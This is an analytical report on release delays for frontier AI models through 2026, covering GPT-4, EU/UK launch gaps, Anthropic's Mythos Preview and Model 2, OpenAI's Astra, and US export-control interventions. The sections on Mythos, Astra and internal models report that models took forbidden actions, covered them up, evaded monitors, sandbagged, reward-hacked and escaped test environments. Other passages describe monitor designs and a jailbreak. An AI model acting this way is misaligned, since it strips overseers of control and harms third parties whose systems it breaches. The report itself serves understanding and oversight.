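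Ordinary development work therefore explains more of the wait between August and March than deliberate delay does, though not all of it. OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before release. It had tested similar versions earlier, but a company that had finished its product in August would not still have been testing new versions in March. Some of the delay was deliberate, since OpenAI named acceleration risk as a reason, but it never said how much. GPT-4 is thus a weak precedent for holding back a finished product for half a year, and a much better example of how long insiders can know about a large advance while they turn it into something they can sell.

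### What the forecasters told OpenAI

Before the launch, OpenAI recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the launch's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received.

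OpenAI launched in March anyway, rather than waiting another six months until September 2023. The system card does not give the size of the predicted reduction, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecasters expected the delay to slow rivals by a week or by a year. A large effect, but not a tiny one, might have justified withholding the model's benefits from users for six months.

Nobody can check the forecast against events, because the delay never happened. At best, researchers could score the forecasters' predictions about the actual launch, if OpenAI published them. OpenAI called the method experimental and cautioned about publicity from its recent launches. Staying quiet does little to slow rivals if anyone can try a striking new ability for themselves.

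This is still an unusual case of a developer asking outsiders to estimate how strongly rivals respond to a release, which is the main quantity missing from the formal models of racing. Even without published numbers, the forecast is some evidence that delay can slow a race. It does not show whether the slower race would have been safer, because that depends on what companies did with the extra time.

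### Launches delayed in the EU and UK

Much better data exist on how much later models reach some regions than others. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the United States, and uses public sources to assess the most likely reason for any difference.

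Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Companies rarely delayed or withheld the model that ranked highest on Epoch's index of capabilities. UK users never had to wait for it. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it held that rank, although developers there could use it through the API from the start.

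GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, which leaves three unexplained in the published summary. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more difficulty than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the dataset, when regulators could not yet enforce them.

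The attributions are the least certain part because they rest on public explanations. A company whose product isn't ready for a market may prefer to blame the regulator. The percentages also give a minor update the same weight as a major new model.

These regional delays start when a model goes on sale in the United States. By then the public knows about the model, and European officials and researchers can read other people's tests of it. A delay can keep a tool from users for months, but knowledge of the model is no longer limited to a small group of insiders. Regional delays are therefore a poor substitute for the interval between training and first release.

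Regional delays have become less common, and GovAI found none among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. But during the same months, developers gave several models, including Claude Mythos and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, only to selected organisations. Because a model with no public release anywhere cannot count as late in Europe, the share of delayed launches can fall to zero while companies withhold their most capable models from most people everywhere.

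### Are the waits getting shorter?

The drop in the table from nine months for GPT-2 to about four weeks for GPT-5 tells us little, because GPT-2's interval starts with a public announcement and GPT-5's with an outside tester's first access. If GPT-4's interval were counted from the internal test of its launch version, it would be four days, and the trend would run the other way.

A fair test needs the same starting point for each model. A list compiled with an AI model and spot-checked by hand, miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, allows two rough attempts for OpenAI:

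- OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch. For GPT-4o, in 2024, outside testers started about two and a half months before launch. The wait shortened.
- METR received OpenAI's o1-preview 9 days before its launch in September 2024 and the first checkpoint of GPT-5 28 days before its launch in August 2025. The wait lengthened.

Both comparisons are weak evidence. Recruiting people differs from giving them access, and METR is only one tester. Its access depends as much on OpenAI's arrangements as on when the model was ready.

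The best evidence that waits have shortened comes from measuring the time between the end of training and release. That interval was at least 195 days for GPT-4 and, judging by the knowledge cutoff, at most about three months for Claude Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1's wait was shorter even though neither figure is exact. But the models come from different companies, and GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, while Fable 5.1 updated an existing line of models, with safeguards and tests that Anthropic had already built. Updates probably reach the public faster now than GPT-4 did, but this comparison does not establish that major new models do.

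The time between releases, which journalists and companies also cite, does not measure how long each finished model waited. Suppose a company finishes a model on the first of every month and holds each for six months. An observer who sees a new model every month might conclude that the company rushes its products out, even though six finished models are waiting at any time. In general, the number of models waiting equals the release rate multiplied by the average wait, as long as both stay steady. More frequent releases could mean shorter waits or more training runs at once.

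The time between public launches does not show when a company's staff began using a stronger model, as Anthropic's dates from early 2026 illustrate. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. On 24 February, only 19 days after the second launch, its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. Anthropic gave selected partners access six weeks later but never released the model to the public.

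When Astra appeared, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. A slower pace may mean that a company is holding models back, that training took longer, or that an experiment failed.

### Missing models and missing dates

Even if every wait were measured from the same starting point, models without published dates would still be missing. Companies have more reason to publish an interval when it makes them look careful. OpenAI advertised GPT-4's six-month interval, and both Anthropic and OpenAI explained their 2026 delays at length. A developer that finished a routine model and sold it two weeks later would gain little by announcing it. This selection makes the average wait look longer than it is.

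Records of outside testing are also incomplete. miclchen's compilation includes only models for which someone disclosed the length of outside testing, and miclchen warns that these may not be typical. Many other models had outside tests of unknown length. Developers who gave testers generous access are presumably more willing to publish the dates, although several of the disclosed periods are embarrassingly short.

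Models that remain secret distort the record in the other direction. The table includes a wait only once it has ended, so a model withheld for two years and still unreleased is left out. This affects recent years most and can create a false trend. Suppose companies always release half their models after one month and half after eight. By December 2026, every model finished in 2025 has come out, and the average wait is four and a half months. Of the models finished in September and October 2026, only those with one-month waits have come out, so the average wait appears to have fallen to one month.

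The available dates may leave out long waits that are still under way. In late 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI describe unreleased models far stronger than those on sale. If either company had finished a model in August 2026 and held it for seven months, as OpenAI held GPT-4, it would release the model in March 2027. Until then, long waits would appear to have ended.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They count each surviving patient as having lived at least as long as the trial observed, so the longest survival times are not left out of the average. The method would also work for AI models, but only if developers reported that an unreleased model exists and when they finished it. They could report this without describing the model's capabilities.

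## How Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their reasons for holding back three models in 2026, which release dates alone seldom reveal. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and in August it described a stronger internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August and released it in September. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both as preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant convincing investors that they were growing and governments that they were acting with restraint.

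### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Early results during training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities, and Anthropic feared that the model could damage the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as a checkpoint did well enough on the tests run during training, including as a coding agent that acts on company systems with little supervision. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before wide internal use for the first time, according to the model's system card.

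During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model as an agent. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal activity) ran about a dozen quick sets of tests in parallel. These included the following:

- An automated auditor put the model through many invented situations. The team repeated this with a version altered to be less likely to notice that it was in a test.
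- The team checked whether the model could evade monitoring, and whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities.
- They replayed a week of real requests from staff to coding agents and examined how the new model handled them.
- Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. The team recommended going ahead, and internal use began on 24 February after research leaders reviewed the recommendation.

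The review missed the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most. Over the following weeks, early versions of the model sometimes used reckless means to get around obstacles, such as using credentials nobody had given them, and in rare cases hid what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and adjusted the training several times in response. Anthropic admits it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them.

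Part of the explanation is that the failures were rare. Anthropic's monitoring later found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, so a team that examined 100,000 sessions in a day would have had at most a 10% chance of seeing one. Attempts to get around restrictions were more common, at just under one in 10,000 responses, and a large enough sample would probably have contained some. But the sample also had to resemble real work, and the automated auditor could not convincingly imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour occurred. A small testing group also gave the model less varied tasks than the whole staff later did. Anthropic adds that the short deadline led testers to look for blatant failures.

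A full week of the same tests might therefore have found little more. Raising such a low detection rate requires a better test. Monitored use by staff was the test that worked, but it exposed Anthropic to the risk it was trying to measure. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for later models. It will rehearse on an earlier checkpoint first and run more tests inside the tools that staff use.

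By April, staff were relying heavily on the model to write code, generate data and work as an autonomous agent. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged these errors tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones. It rated the overall risk of the model causing serious harm on its own initiative as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

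### Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of what people might do with it. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write programs to exploit them, without human help. In earlier work on Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did so very reliably, though in a test setting without some of the browser's defences.

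In an outside tester's evaluation, the model also completed a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than 10 hours. No frontier model had finished it before, though the simulated network had no active defenders. The model failed in a second simulation, of industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured and updated test environment.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

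Anthropic's decision to withhold the model did not come from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy apparently would have allowed it to put the model on general sale.

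Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, which roughly limited the defenders' head start. It also found that checking flaws, reporting them and getting patches installed had become slower than finding them. How much defenders gain from more time with the model therefore depends on how quickly maintainers can deal with the flaws it finds, which is presumably why Anthropic planned to shift its support towards repairs.

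### Fable 5 and its safeguards

In the same 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and said its safeguards were now robust enough for general release.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they concern somewhat different safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards precise enough to block attacks while letting ordinary users do legitimate security work. Fable 5's safeguards are much blunter. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request and pass anything related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In biology and chemistry this affects most requests, including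 harmless ones. Anthropic said it accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model as soon as it safely could. But those safeguards must have been nearly ready on 2 June, and a reader of that day's announcement would not have guessed it.

Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to search for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before people use them widely. It also began keeping business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

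The public got a model of this class 105 days after Anthropic's staff and 63 days after the first Glasswing partners, but without the abilities that had caused the delay. Only the partners kept access to those abilities, and they could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity safeguards. A US export-control order soon forced Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily.

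### Marketing, or a shortage of chips?

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, dismissed the case for withholding Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing", according to index.vn. People with less at stake also had doubts. An expert quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* suspected hype because outsiders could not try the model. After the podcaster Rob Wiblin presented a video on the model's dangers, critics called him alarmist. He replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

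A second suspicion was that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the model to everyone. The newsletter Universe of AI describes a leaked memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer called Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing power a "strategic misstep". The newsletter doesn't connect this with Mythos, but a company short of chips would have a reason to keep an expensive model from millions of users. Anthropic did ration Fable 5. It included the model in subscriptions only until 22 June and planned to charge extra after that until it had more capacity.

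Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tests the first suspicion against the public evidence, and separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, two skills that the argument had treated as one. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them on exploits, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Critics who had found the two models equal were relying on tests of an early Mythos checkpoint or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

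The evidence is much less clear for finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Glasswing, and a search on that scale would turn up more flaws with almost any capable model. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model outdid earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

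The jump in exploits makes the delay reasonable, because attackers need working exploits. The 10,000 flaws Glasswing found are weaker support for it, since defenders with the same budget might have found many of them using models already on sale. British government testers had access to the model, so the complaint that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account is only partly right. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

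Epoch's review does not address the shortage of chips. The best evidence on that is from June, when Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone while still blocking cybersecurity work. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview. A shortage of chips doesn't explain the block, because each blocked request goes to another large model that also needs chips. The shortage may help explain why Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Scarce chips and publicity could have made that decision easier, but the danger was a sufficient reason on its own.

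### Model 2

On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed in a 186-page risk report that it had an internal model, Model 2, that was better than Mythos 5 and that it had no plan to release. Anthropic publishes these reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agent work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Its improvement over Mythos 5 was noticeable but smaller than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A second internal model, Model 1, was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff.

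Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and tests but never intends to sell. It did not describe the model as too dangerous to release. Its explanation is plausible, since a modest improvement may not repay the cost of new safeguards, tests and a launch. Whatever the reason for withholding the model, Anthropic's staff work with a better one than anyone outside the company can use.

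The same report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Although staff were relying more on Model 2, Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of the model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

The public knows about Model 2 only because Anthropic publishes risk reports, and a model that staff adopted just after one report could go unmentioned for up to six months.

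### Astra's four weeks

In early August, OpenAI was still securing its research computers after the Hugging Face break-in when new evaluations of Astra showed a large advance in coding and cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told the public the next day. A later post dates the conclusion to 7 August.

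A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches this level if it can independently plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Without waiting to be sure that Astra could do either, OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

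OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the largest training run was still on hold and that a significant number of Astra tasks were waiting to move to more secure computers, with safety research moving first.

In the new monitoring system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after first doing something suspicious, which is a long time for a model that writes exploits. Monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

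On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, it had used a single web page to get through a well-protected browser and take over the computer. It had also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. The framework now required protection against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions unasked.

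OpenAI had trained Astra to resist jailbreaks to reduce misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers were meant to catch much of the rest. The company also extended its internal monitoring to customers to guard against unauthorised actions, and built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting targets placed around very difficult tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is a good result, but it is weaker evidence about failures that OpenAI has not yet seen, because the test was based on a known one.

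One safeguard, monitoring the model's written reasoning, had also become less reliable with Astra. OpenAI found that Astra could control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and was less likely to reveal incriminating plans in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, but these results suggest that monitors would catch less of the misbehavior that does occur.

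OpenAI still gave no release date on 1 September, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. It launched Astra two days later, four weeks after the finding that had delayed the launch. The staggered release annoyed users who had to wait, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Altman apologised and promised wider access soon. Customers also faced false alarms, which could pause or stop long tasks unrelated to security.

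### A written threshold or a judgement

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview by choice, while OpenAI had committed in writing to slow down if a model like Astra appeared. The main practical difference was that OpenAI's threshold applied to development as well as release, so the company had to interrupt its own work until it met the new security rules. Anthropic's April decision restricted only outsiders, and its staff had waited one day to use the model internally.

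A written threshold also makes a decision easier to check, because anyone can compare OpenAI's conduct with its framework and object if the company ignores it. If no rule requires a choice, a company can reverse it without breaking any rule. A finding is also easier to announce promptly when the framework already has a name for it. The public heard of Astra's possible rating within a day, while Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities publicly six weeks after its staff began using the model.

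Discretion can cover dangers the rules leave out. Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability, although its policy gave it no reason to. OpenAI also used discretion when it stopped training in response to the Hugging Face break-in, not because a model had crossed a threshold. On 18 August it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The threshold therefore explains only part of OpenAI's slowdown.

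Thresholds can also change. According to Axios, Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models under certain conditions. A threshold that triggers a delay doesn't determine when the delay ends. OpenAI released Astra once it believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and Anthropic released Fable 5 once it considered its classifiers robust enough. Neither company announced in advance which test results would be good enough, so both relied on their own judgement when commercial pressure was greatest.

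Others could copy one feature of OpenAI's rule. It took effect when the company could not rule out the danger, 26 days before it concluded that the danger was real. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, Astra's development would have continued under the old security rules for most of August.

### Keeping models inside for good

By November, sources told Mills, employees at both companies were debating whether safeguards could make the next models fit for release. Many no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and the sources described those models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some colleagues thought the problems could be fixed. Others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently or stop training new ones.

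Their technical worries resemble OpenAI's findings on Astra. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. Sources also reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to trick them.

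The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no test results that would let outsiders judge how bad the problem is. People who are alarmed may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But leading figures at both companies had publicly expressed similar concerns. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

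In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that confining a model does not make it safe and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson ruled out keeping a model internal permanently. Both companies continued to release models, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 that same month.

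The summer's incidents support Anthropic's point about confinement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from an isolated test environment, and according to Mills they included unreleased models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, though Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that they did not technically escape, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. In both cases, models harmed third parties. In a smaller incident, testers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of its environment, and it went on to post details of its method on public websites without being asked.

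OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, the model was more dangerous in the laboratory than it would have been on sale, because testers had removed safeguards that customers' versions kept. Some tests require removing safeguards, but the isolation around those tests must then be stronger than the safeguards removed, and the isolation in July was too weak.

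Release still carries risks. An internal model is used by at most thousands of monitored staff, whereas criminals and hostile governments try every day to get around a public model's safeguards. Keeping a model internal reduces that danger, but it does little about the danger of a model acting on its own, and it widens the gap between internal and public models.

Mills describes a compromise that some people favour, in which companies would keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products based on the models' work in areas such as science and mathematics. Outsiders could benefit from a model without being able to instruct it. Its developer would still run it every day, probably on more tasks as the business grew. The developer would therefore depend on the kind of isolation and monitoring that OpenAI tightened only after its agents had broken into another company.

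## When the US government set the timing

Anthropic chose when to launch Claude Fable 5, but three days later the US government in effect took it off the market. Within two weeks of that, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which had not yet gone on sale. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked this of an American AI company ahead of a launch.

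### The order of 2 June

Officials already had some access to unreleased models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it also agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed ahead of guardrails to beat China.

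An executive order followed, largely because of concern about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that President Trump postponed a ceremony because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological edge. He signed the order less than two weeks later, on 2 June.

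The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to write the tests, set the threshold and design a framework under which developers could do three things:

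- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days in the text end at the limited release, though news reports often describe them as running up to public release. Officials could therefore have a model for much longer than a month before the public gets it. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and then kept the model with selected partners for six weeks, officials would have had it for 72 days by the public release.

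The order creates no duty to take part and no penalty for refusing. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing one. But a later clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: nineteen days off the market

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. News Times (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties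 but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off every user's access. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explains that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A check at login might not have been enough anyway. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many businesses had built the models into their own tools, so a foreign employee could be using Fable 5 without an Anthropic account.

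The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, attackers could already get the same help from other models.

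Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the administration gives a different account. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials said Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a further worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. That worry would explain a restriction on foreigners better than the jailbreak does, since American criminals could have used the jailbreak too.

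Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

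Mayer Brown, another law firm, considered much of this new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and it had never used the rule on military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The firm did accept that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for its concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

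*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) is an 18 June letter in which four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked for the technical evidence, and asked whether other models had the same capability and whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would have to happen for the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide. Anthropic needed those last two answers as much as Congress did, because a company can't plan to meet a condition for release that it doesn't know.

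On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" in talks and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think so well of the old safeguards, the case for the suspension looks weak. CAISI had by then stopped publishing its reviews, so outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the findings.

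Anthropic had also tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before the launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This didn't prevent the suspension, partly because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work remains to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure.

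### GPT-5.6: about twenty customers first

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, and Altman discussed the model at the White House in early June. OpenAI expected to release the model in stages, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the first group to around 20.

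Two White House offices made the request, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly supports that description. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the level GPT-6 Astra reached later that summer.

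The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI objected to the arrangement in the announcement, writing that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become "the long-term default". It argued mainly that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. It accepted the process because it thought doing so was the quickest way to a wide release while the government was still working out its procedure.

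CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the models would go on general release two days later. It is unclear what the extra testing achieved. OpenAI did not answer when Nextgov asked whether it had changed the models during the review.

The two sides also disagreed about what had happened. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official was right about the law. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

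However, OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after its main rival had lost two products overnight. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made the connection explicit at a House hearing in July. When a congressman doubted that the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). A developer can still refuse to take part, but it has to consider how Commerce might respond.

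### How long does a review take?

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Binding letter after launch | Request before launch |
| Restriction began | 12 June | 26 June |
| First approved organisations | 26 June, more than 100 (Mythos 5 only) | 26 June, about 20 |
| General access | 1 July (Fable 5 only) | 9 July |
| Days from restriction to general access | 19 | 13 |
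| Known change to the product | New classifier | None disclosed |

These figures include much more than testing. During Anthropic's 19 days, the company built and tested the new classifier and held what Semafor describes as intense daily talks with officials. The government may not have caused all of OpenAI's 13-day delay, because the company might have released the model in stages anyway. The 13 days also leave out officials' earlier involvement, which began with the first previews in late May and lasted about six weeks in total.

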